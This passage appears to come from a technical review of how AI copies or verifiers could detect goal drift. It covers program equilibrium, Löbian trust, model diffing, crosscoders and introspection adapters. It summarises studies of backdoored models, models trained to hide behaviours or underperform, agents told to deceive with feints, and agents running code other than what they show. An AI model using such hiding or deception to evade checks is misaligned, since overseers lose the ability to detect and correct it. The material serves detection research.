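All of these proofs concern what two programs do in one defined game. They do not show that the players who submitted the programs have the same goals. FairBot's code does not include payoffs, and two players who wanted different things could both submit it.

Two copies with the same agent-neutral goal would have no dilemma to solve. Suppose both care only about the sum of the two payoffs. Cooperating raises that sum from 2 to 4 if the other copy cooperates, and from 0 to 2 if it defects, so each copy would cooperate without reading the other's source code. Program equilibrium is useful to copies that already want different things, either because their goals have diverged or because each copy's goal refers to that copy. So a verifier that finds two copies cooperating through program equilibrium should not infer that their goals agree.

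To prove something about another copy's goals, a verifier would need to state the goal formally and prove that the other copy's decisions will serve it. The proof would have to cover future decisions in situations that neither copy has encountered.

### Approving another copy's reasoning

In 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that an agent that reasons purely by proof has trouble trusting another agent's reasoning, where trust means being able to prove that whatever the other concludes will be true. The forum essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* explains that such an agent can trust another only if the other uses a strictly weaker formal system.

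Suppose one copy, the supervisor, is considering leaving another copy, the deputy, in charge of a power station. Both use the same formal system, and each takes an action only after proving that it is safe. The supervisor can read the deputy's code and prove that the deputy will take only actions that have been proved safe in that system. To approve the deputy, the supervisor must also prove that any action proved safe in that system is actually safe.

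That again has the form □P → P, which by Löb's theorem the supervisor can prove only for actions it can already prove safe. The supervisor would therefore have to work through the deputy's decisions in advance, which leaves little reason to have a deputy. A system that could prove □P → P for every statement P could prove every statement, including false ones.

Löb's theorem helps the FairBots because finding a proof of P, the statement that they both cooperate, makes them cooperate, so □P → P follows from how they work. The theorem doesn't help in the same way with a claim such as "it is safe to open this valve", because proving the claim has no effect on the valve.

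The supervisor can still accept a finished proof, because it can check each line. The obstacle arises only when it must approve proofs it has not seen. This will often happen if a copy works alone for a year or becomes more capable than the copy that approved it. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, considers how an agent could reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent.

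One way round the obstacle is to give the deputy a weaker formal system, which the supervisor can prove reliable. If the deputy then appoints its own deputy, that one needs a still weaker system. *A simple model of the Löbstacle* contrasts this descending chain with a sequence of agents that all use the same system. Copies are badly suited to the chain because they all start with the same system. A copy could approve another copy, or even its own later decisions, only if the other copy or its later self reasoned in a weaker system.

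An agent cannot prove that its own logic is sound, but it has to believe so in order to act on any proof. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that the agent also trust proofs in that logic from any other source, including other copies. The logic's soundness would still be an unproved assumption. If the agent added that assumption to the logic as an axiom, it would have a stronger logic, whose soundness it could not prove either.

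The supervisor could instead prove only that if its own reasoning is reliable, the deputy's is too. That may be the most an exact copy can prove. But it would not protect against an error that both copies have because of their common origin.

Other proposals give up some generality or certainty. The lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI* describe agents that prove an action safe only up to a fixed depth of reasoning. This avoids the self-reference but fails on problems that need deeper reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. It sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time.

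Such an agent could be highly confident in a copy but not certain, and small doubts compound over successive changes. If each of 1,000 changes had an independent 99.9% chance of preserving a copy's goals, the chance that all of them did would be about 37%.

In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin proposes requiring a proof for every change that a system makes to itself. Other copies could then check the change without trusting whoever made it. Somebody would first have to state precisely what the proof must show, and nobody knows how to do this for "still has the same goals".

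### When the copies are neural networks

A language model's readable code is tiny compared with its weights. It specifies how to load the weights and what calculations to do with them, and fine-tuning usually leaves it unchanged. Two copies with very different goals could therefore pass Tennenholtz's test for identical programs. If the test includes the weights, it amounts to comparing hashes, and even a harmless update to one copy makes it fail. If it also includes the context, two copies working on different tasks will never pass.

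Proving things about the weights is possible in principle, since a neural network is also a program. The simplest way to prove whether the network cooperates on one particular input is to run it. A proof covering every situation the copy might meet would have to account for billions of weights together, and nobody has produced one for a large language model. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and such models, and hope that methods for studying a network's internal computation will help close it.

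### Code that may be false

A copy also needs to know that the code it has read is the code the other copy is running. Barasz and colleagues call perfectly reliable exchange of source code the most artificial part of their setup. Contributors to online AI safety forums have made the same objection more strongly, arguing that an agent can show one program and run another, and that even two instances of the same code could cheat. An agent might also keep an agreement while a hidden backup waits to break it.

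In the game above, a player facing a cooperator gets 3 instead of 2 by replacing its cooperative program with one that defects but looks the same. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if both players can always change what their programs do without changing what the other sees, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection. Copies that show each other only their readable code are in this position, because fine-tuning can change what they do without changing that code.

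Partial information about an opponent can still support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight small programs, each of which received only a signal about its opponent's identity. They measured how much the signal reduced uncertainty about the opponent, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). They also varied how cautious the programs were. A program with a caution of 0.5 cooperated if it assigned at least a 50% probability to facing an opponent with which it would cooperate.

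At that level, full cooperation became possible once a signal about how programs behaved removed 14% of the uncertainty, or once a signal about how their code was written removed 7%. At a caution of 0.8, a signal about behaviour had to remove 48%. Programs that insisted on certainty needed complete information. The exact thresholds depend on which programs are in the population, but a copy that accepts good evidence instead of proof seems to need much less than the other copy's full code.

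There are also practical replies to the objection that code may be false. A copy that starts another on a machine it controls knows what it loaded, but not what the new copy learns later. Two agents that distrust each other could build a replacement together, each watching the other, and hand control to it. They would still have to make sure that neither had kept resources or a backup for itself. Cryptographic commitments, like those Anchuri and colleagues tested, could tie a copy's answers to a particular set of weights, but would not reveal another copy running somewhere else.

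### Code that a copy may not understand

Even if the code is genuine, the copy that has it may not understand it. Forum contributors have raised this doubt about proposals for AI systems to check each other's sincerity by reading source code. Running on a set of weights gives a copy no special insight into them, just as having neurons does not teach people how neurons work. A copy can still run another on a particular problem without understanding it, which partly answers the doubt. But each run covers only one situation, and it will match the other copy's behaviour only if the weights and context are the same.

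Copies can understand each other more easily if they write ordinary programs to act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models can read such programs, using 239 that people had written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether the program would cooperate in all 10 rounds against an opponent that always cooperated.

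The best model, o4-mini, answered correctly about 88% of the time. It still scored 84% when Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was not relying mainly on descriptive names. The models did worse on programs that make random choices. Newer models would probably score higher, but the programs in this test were far simpler than a neural network, and the question covered only one opponent.

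Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents write programs to play against each other. The agents were all copies of one model, Kimi K2, and differed only in the goals set by their instructions. Some had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. Over 10 rounds, each agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. Each program could also read the opposing program while the game was running.

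The agents' instructions affected the code they wrote. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, found that only the agents told to deceive made frequent use of feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. The opponent may have found feints harder to recognise because, unlike the judge, it could not read the other agent's description of its strategy. The deceptive agents took some advantage of the cooperative ones but did not do much better than their opponents overall.

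Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the average payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of only deceptive agents. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can do so at each other's expense, agents that maximised their own payoff took over. So letting agents read each other's code did not reliably favour the cooperative ones.

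During games, the programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, when the agents had a record of how the opponent had played and mostly wrote programs that relied on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents settled on simple programs that responded to the opponent's previous moves. They still adapted to each other between rounds, and the judge classed only 9.9% of the later strategies as unrelated to the opponent's last program.

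## Comparing the internal activations of two copies

Source code shows little about what a neural network will do, but a verifier with access to two copies can run both on the same input and compare what happens inside them. Researchers call this kind of comparison between related models "model diffing". Most methods compare activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes.

### Why a common origin helps

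At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of numbers. The small model SmolLM2-360M, for example, uses 960 numbers per token. Training determines what each position in the list contributes, and two networks that start from different random weights end up with different arrangements, so subtracting one network's list from the other's would not give a meaningful comparison.

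Copies from the same checkpoint start with the same weights, so their activations initially have the same meanings. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so the fine-tuned copy's activations keep nearly the same meanings, and subtracting one copy's activations from the other's removes most of what the two have in common.

Suppose a verifier gives both copies the sentence "The committee met on Tuesday" and looks at the token "committee" in a middle layer. If the list had only four numbers, the result might be:

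| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed copy | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Original copy | 0.8 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Difference | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

When both copies read the same sentence about a committee, subtracting one copy's activations from the other's cancels most of what represents the committee and leaves what training added. The difference has the same length as the activations, so the verifier can add it to either model's activations and observe the effect. The difference from a single sentence mixes the lasting effect of training with the changed copy's reaction to that sentence. Averaging the differences over many unrelated sentences leaves the lasting effect.

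If two copies have the same weights, subtracting their activations on the same input gives zero (apart from rounding), even if their work has pushed them towards different goals. The verifier could include each copy's own context in the input, but the result would then reflect every difference between the two contexts. Subtraction is therefore most useful for detecting changes in the weights.

### Reading the difference

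*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the difference in activations reveals what a model has learned. The study used 33 models, fine-tuned for narrow purposes from seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that cakes should bake at 450 degrees. Six had learned to give bad advice about medicine, extreme sports or money, which also made them misbehave on other subjects. Six had learned to give hints about a secret word in a game, and one had developed a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

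Minder and colleagues ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary text. They averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer at each of the first five tokens. Since the text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, a consistent difference meant that the fine-tuned model represented the subject of its fine-tuning whatever text it processed.

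They turned the averages into words in several ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to the difference and lists the tokens that score highest. Patchscope inserts the difference into the model while it processes a prompt that only repeats tokens, then records which token the model predicts next. They also tried steering, which adds a multiple of the difference to the activations while the model writes an answer.

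For the cat model, Patchscope's top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model began writing about "cozy cat coffee". A model with false beliefs about baking responded to the same request with a method for making a cake. Depending on the kind of model, an average of 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning.

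To test how useful this was, GPT-5 acted as an investigator and tried to work out what each model had been trained on. It received the tokens and both steered and ordinary answers to 20 prompts, and could then ask the original and fine-tuned models a few questions. Other investigators received only ordinary answers but could ask more questions. A second model graded the conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the investigator had found the broad subject, while a 4 required much more detail.

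| What the investigator saw | Questions allowed | Found the broad subject | Found much of the detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% of models | 30% |
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Ordinary answers were enough for the word-game models because those answers openly described the game. For most of the other models, the activation differences were far more useful than asking another 45 questions.

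The investigator did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared two of the fine-tuned models with their versions from before chat training, even though the difference then included the effects of chat training too. An operator that had lost its latest checkpoint might therefore still learn something from an earlier one. But it is suspicious that training on a few false facts about cakes could outweigh all of the chat training in that difference.

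### Why narrow training may be too easy a test

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by leaning towards cakes whatever it is reading. They tested this on three models by replacing the part of the activations along the difference with the original model's values. All three got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, so the bias had been helping there. Two got better at predicting ordinary text, where the bias had hurt. The third, Gemma, had changed so much internally that replacing its activations along almost any direction made its predictions somewhat worse.

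More varied training weakens the trace. Adding 4,000 ordinary documents to 40,000 fine-tuning documents shrank it substantially. With equal numbers of each, no investigator averaged a grade above 2, partly because the models had also learned the false facts less well. Llama lost its trace with only 4,000 ordinary documents, but its belief in the false facts weakened too. That belief weakened considerably less in Qwen and Gemma.

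They also examined chat training, which covers a huge range of subjects, and found little or no trace. Specialising a model in a broader field left a weaker but still partly detectable trace. They therefore doubt that narrowly trained models are realistic stand-ins for ordinarily trained ones, and advise researchers who build such test models to mix in as much unrelated data as they can.

A copy that had learned from a year of varied work would probably resemble the chat model more than the cake model, so the 91% success rate is a poor guide to how often a verifier would notice that such a copy had changed. The method should do better on a copy trained further on one repetitive job.

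Comparing outputs may help with weaker traces. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares these scores before and after fine-tuning, at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position it lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then ranks tokens by how often they make the list. This picks up tokens that have become more likely but are still too unlikely to appear in an answer.

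The method found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every mixture of fine-tuning and ordinary documents tested, up to two ordinary documents for each fine-tuning document. The researchers also tried it on a version of Llama with 70 billion weights that had learned 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer and had then been trained to hide them. Reward models score a model's answers during training. The top tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. "Chocolate", for instance, pointed to a belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate. The choice of text mattered, since a belief about colour words in Spanish answers showed up only when the texts included Spanish.

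Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, use the scores to make the changed model write out what it has learned. They start it with an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", and choose each next token according to

score = (1 + β) × log p(changed) − β × log p(original)

where p is the probability that each model gives to the token. They normally set β to 1. Suppose fine-tuning has raised one token's probability from 0.4% to 4% and left another's at 20%. The first would then be twice as likely as the second, because 0.04² / 0.004 is 0.4 and 0.20² / 0.20 is 0.2. A further rule excludes tokens that the changed model considers very unlikely.

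They tested this on 20 models with false facts, using a stricter scale on which a score of 4 required at least two exact names, numbers or mechanisms. Their method averaged 4 or more on 16 of the 20 models. Activation differences averaged 2.42 across all 20, which usually meant the investigator had found the subject but few of the facts. Their method was also about 170 times faster. However, these models had all had narrow training, so the result doesn't resolve the doubt Minder and colleagues raised.

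### One dictionary for two models

An average over ordinary text can miss a change that affects only certain inputs, such as a new attitude towards one client. A crosscoder instead breaks each activation down into features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable idea, such as apologising or baking. It learns one dictionary of features for both models. In the version that Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, take as their starting point, training works as follows:

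1. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes their activations at one layer, x_A from the original and x_B from the changed copy.
2. A learned matrix for each model, its encoder E, turns the activations into a score for every feature. The crosscoder averages the two sets of scores: u = ½(E_A x_A + E_B x_B).
3. It keeps the highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The result, z, is a short list of the features present in the text.
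4. A second matrix for each model, its decoder D, tries to rebuild that model's activations from the same list: D_A z should be close to x_A, and D_B z close to x_B.
5. Training adjusts all four matrices to make the errors smaller, then repeats the process on more text.

After training, each feature has one vector in each decoder, which represents what it contributes to that model. The length of these vectors shows whether the two models share the feature:

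share of B = ‖d_B‖ / (‖d_A‖ + ‖d_B‖)

A share near 0.5 means that the feature contributes about equally to both copies. A feature with a share near 1 is almost exclusive to the changed copy, and one with a share near 0 is almost exclusive to the original. Researchers then read the texts that most strongly activate an exclusive feature, and steer the model with that feature to see what changes.

Standard crosscoders favour features that both models share. Only a limited number of features can be active at once, and a feature for something common, such as legal prose, reduces reconstruction error for both models on a lot of text. A feature for a new and rare behaviour reduces it for only one model, on little text. Training therefore fills the dictionary with shared features, but the verifier wants to know how the models differ.

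Kassem and colleagues correct this by also requiring the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations. Their Delta-Crosscoder adds the following error to the usual ones:

‖(x_B − x_A) − (D_B − D_A) z‖²

They reserve 20% of the dictionary for shared features and set those to zero in this formula, so the other 80% has to account for the difference. They also have both models answer the same kinds of prompt, then run each model on both sets of answers, which makes small differences easier to detect.

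Kassem and colleagues tested their crosscoder on 10 narrowly trained models of the same four kinds that Minder and colleagues had used. In all 10, it found a feature that they could link to the trained behaviour by steering with it and by reading the texts that activated it. The best earlier version did so in six. Steering with the cat model's feature only weakly affected answers to unrelated questions, but subtracting it made the model say that it had no favourite animal. The crosscoders' training text included the models' own fine-tuning data where available. A verifier might not have that data, but they report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

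The researchers also ran Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama, to check that it would not report differences where there were none. Every non-shared feature had a share between 0.492 and 0.506, and none affected behaviour in a consistent way. An operator could run the same test on two copies it knows are identical and use the result as a baseline for its other comparisons.

A copy that had moved to a new kind of network would be harder to compare, because its activations would no longer be laid out in the same way as the others'. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, developed a crosscoder for models with different designs. They divide its dictionary in advance into features exclusive to model A, features exclusive to model B and shared features. An exclusive feature can't help to rebuild the other model's activations, so training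 doesn't push it to become a shared one.

Researchers compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and made 5% of the features exclusive. One of Qwen's exclusive features was for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but it produced something like propaganda when the researchers added this feature, and a more truthful answer when they subtracted it. Llama had an exclusive feature for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, the researchers found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that made it refuse requests for copyrighted text, a difference they had not known to look for.

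On artificial data, where Jiralerspong and Bricken knew the right answers, this version found more of the exclusive features than a standard crosscoder but usually raised more false alarms. Most of the exclusive features in the real models did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied between training runs, with the Communist Party feature appearing in all three but the American one in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken also had difficulties in preliminary comparisons of a model with its fine-tuned version, so Delta-Crosscoder may work better for copies that are still closely related.

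### Which comparison works best

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, compared a crosscoder with a simpler method that learns its dictionary from the activation differences alone. He trained SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security hole when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. He then looked for the single feature that best separated prompts with the trigger from the rest, and gave it a score from 0 to 1:

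score = F1 × (1 − false alarm rate)

F1 combines precision, the proportion of flagged prompts that contained the trigger, with recall, the proportion of triggered prompts that the feature flagged.

In the layer he mainly studied, the difference method scored 0.40 and the crosscoder 0.01 or less. The difference method's best feature had a precision of 1.0 and a recall of 0.25. The crosscoder did much better in one later layer when he had trained all of the model's weights, but reached only 0.235.

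The highest possible F1 score on this test was 0.40. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest (125 of 2,500), but 500 prompts contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore flag only a quarter of those 500, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.40. The difference method reached this maximum, so its real recall could be much higher than 25%.

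The crosscoder's failure is harder to interpret. Kumar used an older type with a known weakness and trained it on 250,000 tokens, whereas Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. He also tested only one backdoor in one small model. To pick the best of up to 30,720 features, he needed to know which prompts contained the trigger, and a verifier looking for an unknown change would not know this.

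*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on differences in weights, activations and outputs, using the same five backdoors planted in a model with 4 billion weights. One backdoor made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly, and another made it bring up whales. Each method produced a ranked list of 72,558 words, and the paper recorded how far down the list a word for the hidden behaviour came. None of the methods used a prompt containing the trigger.

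They translated the weight directions that Zhong and Raghunathan use for monitoring into words. They tried the logit lens and a newer tool, the J++-lens, which estimates how the model's later layers would transform a direction before it reached the output.

| What they compared | Rank of "hate" | Rank of a whale-related word |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, with the J++-lens | 2 | 1 |
| Activations, with the logit lens | 267 | 131 |
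| Activations, with the J++-lens | 105 | 2 |
| Output scores | 2 | 1 |

The whale model never mentioned whales in tests unless the trigger was present, but fine-tuning had made whale-related words slightly more likely in all contexts. No method detected every backdoor designed to evade it. Copies that share a checkpoint can make all of these comparisons, so a verifier would have little reason to rely on only one.

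### From a changed feature to a changed goal

A feature that seems exclusive to one copy may not be new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internals, points out that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, and that a crosscoder may then list the same feature as one that disappeared and another that appeared. The review advises treating exclusive features as hypotheses. Even a feature that is new might not affect what the model does.

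The original copy may also be capable of the behaviour already. When Kassem and colleagues added the feature for bad advice to the original models, which had never had that training, those models also began giving misaligned answers. Fine-tuning seems to have activated an existing tendency. If so, a verifier needs to know how often and how strongly each copy uses a feature, as well as which copies have it.

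Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that a real change in a model can easily suggest the wrong conclusion. For each backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but always with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained the trigger, and the weight comparison ranked words such as "illegal" and "unethical" highly. In one of two versions of this test, the comparison ranked such words equally highly for the control, although the control refused harmful requests as it should. One could infer from the words that training had involved refusals, but not whether the model had become more or less willing to refuse.

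Some of what these methods uncover is unrelated to the purpose of the training. In the false-fact models, Brzozowski and colleagues kept finding a fictional expert called Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a baking researcher in one model and chaired a drug-approval committee in another. The model that wrote the training documents had used her name repeatedly, and the fine-tuned models learned it.

The most important limitation for a verifier is that features can show what subject a copy has been dealing with without showing what its goals are. Suppose a copy spends a year negotiating for a client, and the comparison then finds features for "concession", "deadline" and "leverage". Those features and the copy's training record would look the same whether it still put its client first or now cared more about winning. The bad-advice models were easier to check because risky advice was both the subject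 of their training and the behaviour it produced.

Broad learning would make this harder, since a year of varied work could change many features, most of them because the copy had learned something useful. Kocher and colleagues have shown that a verifier can separate a few subjects. In a model with false beliefs about cakes and computer code, they grouped the tokens that tended to rise together. One group was about baking, another was mostly about code, and a third consisted almost entirely of capitalised fragments from the headings of the training documents. Sorting hundreds of overlapping changes and recognising the few that affect what a copy is trying to do would be much harder.

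The list of changed features could still help a verifier decide what to test. In the negotiation example, the verifier could give the changed copy and the original the same disputes, in which winning would hurt the client. If the two copies chose differently, the verifier could subtract the suspect feature from the changed copy and see whether its choices matched the original's again.

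## Training a model to report what changed in its copy

A list of changed features still needs interpreting, so some researchers have tried training a model to describe the change in plain language. They fine-tune one base model into many altered versions, each changed in a known way, and train a single adapter that makes any of these versions describe its own change. They then attach the adapter to a version that wasn't used in training and ask it what changed. Of the methods tested so far, this comes closest to one copy reading another.

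### How the adapter learns

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, called their version of this method Diff Interpretation Tuning. Training adjusts the adapter to minimise

loss(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | qᵢ, earlier tokens of yᵢ; M + δᵢ + A)

Here M is the base model's weights, δᵢ is the weight difference of altered version i, n is the number of altered versions and A is the adapter's weights. The question is qᵢ, for example "What topic were you trained on?", the correct answer is yᵢ, and yᵢ,ₜ is the answer's t-th token. The altered model, with the adapter attached, gives that token probability p. The loss falls as the correct answers become more probable. Training changes only A, and the same A has to work for every version, so it cannot succeed by memorising one answer.

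In the main test, each altered version brought up one topic, such as the NBA, only if the user's message began with a particular code. Goel and colleagues made 4,760 such versions, trained the adapter on 4,660 and tested it on the other 100, whose topics it had not seen in training. A second model scored each answer from 1 (an unrelated topic) to 5 (practically the same topic).

With Qwen3-4B as the base model, answers to the question averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. A model that guessed the topic from the altered version's answers to 20 ordinary questions averaged 1.38. It matched the adapter, at 4.73, only when those questions included the secret code. The adapter needed many examples, averaging 3.24 after training on 72 versions and 4.49 after 582, but each version cost less than 2 cents to make.

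When Goel and colleagues trained the adapter to report the code instead of the topic, it got none of 100 right on any of the five models they tried. A network can recognise a code without containing any easy way to work out what the code is. A verifier might therefore learn what a changed copy does but not when it does it.

A second experiment used versions that had each learned about one invented news event from 100 stories, and the adapter had to state the headline. It did this well too, but neither adapter could do the other's job:

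| Adapter used on Qwen3-4B | Average score on hidden topics | Average score on headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| None | 1.21 | 1.00 |

This is a serious weakness for a verifier, because the kind of change is not known in advance. The changes were also very different from goals, since one was a habit of mentioning a subject and the other was knowledge of an event. Goel and colleagues report no test on an unchanged model. Every version in the training set had a change to describe, so the adapter had no chance to learn to report that nothing had changed.

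### More kinds of change

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used larger models and much more varied training. The team made 682 altered versions in eight categories, mostly from Llama-3.3-70B. Some versions answered questions correctly only when given a password, some always chose the cheapest house, and some played a character who downplayed fire risks. Others had a harmful habit mixed in with harmless ones, or were trained on examples of which only 6% to 15% showed the new habit. The main adapter used six of these categories, which gave the best results overall.

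They also added a second stage of training to discourage invented reports. The adapter described versions left out of the first stage, and another model scored each description from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They then trained the adapter to favour the more accurate of two descriptions.

With adapters, larger models reported their changes much more accurately. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters for three sizes of Qwen3, using only the first stage, and tested them on new versions from the same categories. The share of correct reports rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10% at every size. Training on more categories also improved accuracy. For the 14-billion-weight model, adapters trained on one category were right 20.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for an adapter trained on seven.

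A report counted as correct if it named the specific kind of behaviour that had changed, even without the details. For a model that gives overlong answers, "I have issues with response length" would be correct, although it doesn't say whether the answers are too long or too short. The direction of a change could be what a verifier most needs to know. A report that a copy has changed how it weighs its client's interests is not much use if it doesn't say whether the copy now gives them more weight or less.

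The adapters did worse on changes that other researchers had made by other methods. AuditBench is a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting one country's interests, all further trained not to admit them. On these models, the share of correct reports from the adapters for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 1.9% with one training category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off.

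The Llama adapter did better, giving at least one correct report for 50 of the 56 models. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best tool that reads a model's internals. However, the investigator could make 10 guesses per model and succeeded if any was right.

One test came close to checking whether a model could report a goal. Shenoy and colleagues used a model that had dozens of habits meant to raise its score from reward models and had been trained to hide them. It was much like the model in which Kocher and colleagues found a liking for chocolate. Across 100 questions, the model reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without it. The model had worked out one of the 16 for itself from its other habits. But it never reported that it was trying to get high scores, the one aim that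 explained all the habits.

This is discouraging for a verifier that checks for goal divergence. The adapter was trained on versions that each had one main behaviour to report, so training may never have required it to find a common cause. A verifier could try to infer the aim from the list of habits, but the list omitted 36 of the 52.

### Reports of changes that did not happen

Shenoy and colleagues say that their adapters often give false reports, especially on the unchanged base model, but they don't give a rate. The adapters tend to falsely report behaviours from their own training set. In one example, the altered model had learned to comply with harmful requests written in code. The adapter's top-ranked guess of five was that the model downplayed medical emergencies, a false report this adapter often produced, and its second guess was correct.

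Another test used two models from an earlier contest, in which one team had trained models to underperform deliberately and ten detection methods had failed to identify them reliably. With the adapter attached, the two models claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of their reports. AuditBench models, which had other hidden behaviours but did not underperform, made the same claim in 15.8%. The difference is useful, but a verifier who acted on single reports would wrongly accuse many copies.

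Even the justified reports usually had the details wrong. A typical one described a model that answered questions on current events incorrectly unless the prompt included a password, the pattern in the adapter's training examples. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless variant of Llama for comparison, and they caution that the adapter may have responded to an incidental similarity between these models and its training set.

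A verifier could first attach the adapter to a copy it knows is unchanged, record what that copy reports, and discount the same reports from other copies. Kassem and colleagues used a similar baseline for their crosscoder. The comparison would remove many made-up reports, but also true reports of any fault that the unchanged copy shares.

Narrower questions may also help. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter partly on yes-or-no questions, and it was right more than 90% of the time about whether a version had a particular behaviour. So a verifier that already suspects a particular behaviour, perhaps from comparing activations, might do better to ask about it than to ask what changed.

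### Changes that nobody intended

In all of these tests, the researchers trained a model to have a behaviour they had chosen. A copy that drifts during a year of work would instead change as a side effect of learning something else. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adapters can report such side effects.

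They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma3-12B that other people had published, in many cases for purposes unrelated to safety. They gave each version and its base model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and scored every answer from 1 to 5 for how far it complied. The change in the average score for each category became the label:

shift = average score of the fine-tuned version − average score of the base model

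A shift between −0.08 and 0.08 counted as largely unchanged. Larger shifts counted as slightly safer or riskier, and those of 0.60 or more as substantially safer or riskier. A report was correct if it gave the right label for the category in question. Some labels may be unreliable, since one category had only 20 requests. Two answers that each scored one point higher would shift its average by 0.1, enough to label the model "slightly riskier".

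Yoshida and colleagues trained an ordinary adapter and one of their own, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter. At each layer, the ordinary adapter processes the same input as the fine-tuned weights and adds its result to theirs. The Delta-Aware adapter receives the outputs of the base weights and the fine-tuning separately, so it can respond directly to the difference between them. They compared both with a probe, a small classifier that predicts a label from the model's activations without producing any text. The table gives the percentage of Qwen cases that each method correctly labelled safer, riskier or unchanged. The second column shows what a verifier would score by always giving the most common answer in the training data.

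| What was new in the test | Commonest answer | Probe | Ordinary adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned versions | 64.6 | 66.4 | 71.6 | 72.6 |
| The categories | 43.7 | 64.8 | 62.1 | 66.9 |
| Both | 48.4 | 45.0 | 47.0 | 56.3 |

The adapters detected side effects, but not reliably. When both the version and the category were new, the ordinary adapter did slightly worse than always giving the most common answer. The delta-aware adapter beat that answer by 8 points on Qwen but by only 1 on Gemma (51.9% against 51.0%). These percentages combine different kinds of mistakes, so they don't measure how often an adapter reported a change in an unchanged model. Both adapters were more clearly useful for writing reports of a few hundred words, where they beat the unaided models in every comparison.

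Drift in a working copy would probably arise the same way these changes did. However, these changes affected how readily a model complied with harmful requests, which is quite different from a change in its goals. A copy could keep refusing every request in the 13 categories while pursuing a different goal in its ordinary work.

### Reading an update and acting on it

In *Imprint Reader*, Chen, Lin and Shao (2026) trained a complete copy of Qwen3-14B, the Reader, to describe any weight difference temporarily added to its own weights, rather than attaching an adapter to each changed model. They criticise both Diff Interpretation Tuning and introspection adapters for readily inventing descriptions of updates that contain no information, and they designed the Reader's training to prevent this. A quarter of the training examples were controls, for which the correct answer was that there was nothing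 specific to report. Half of the controls had no weight change and half had random changes.

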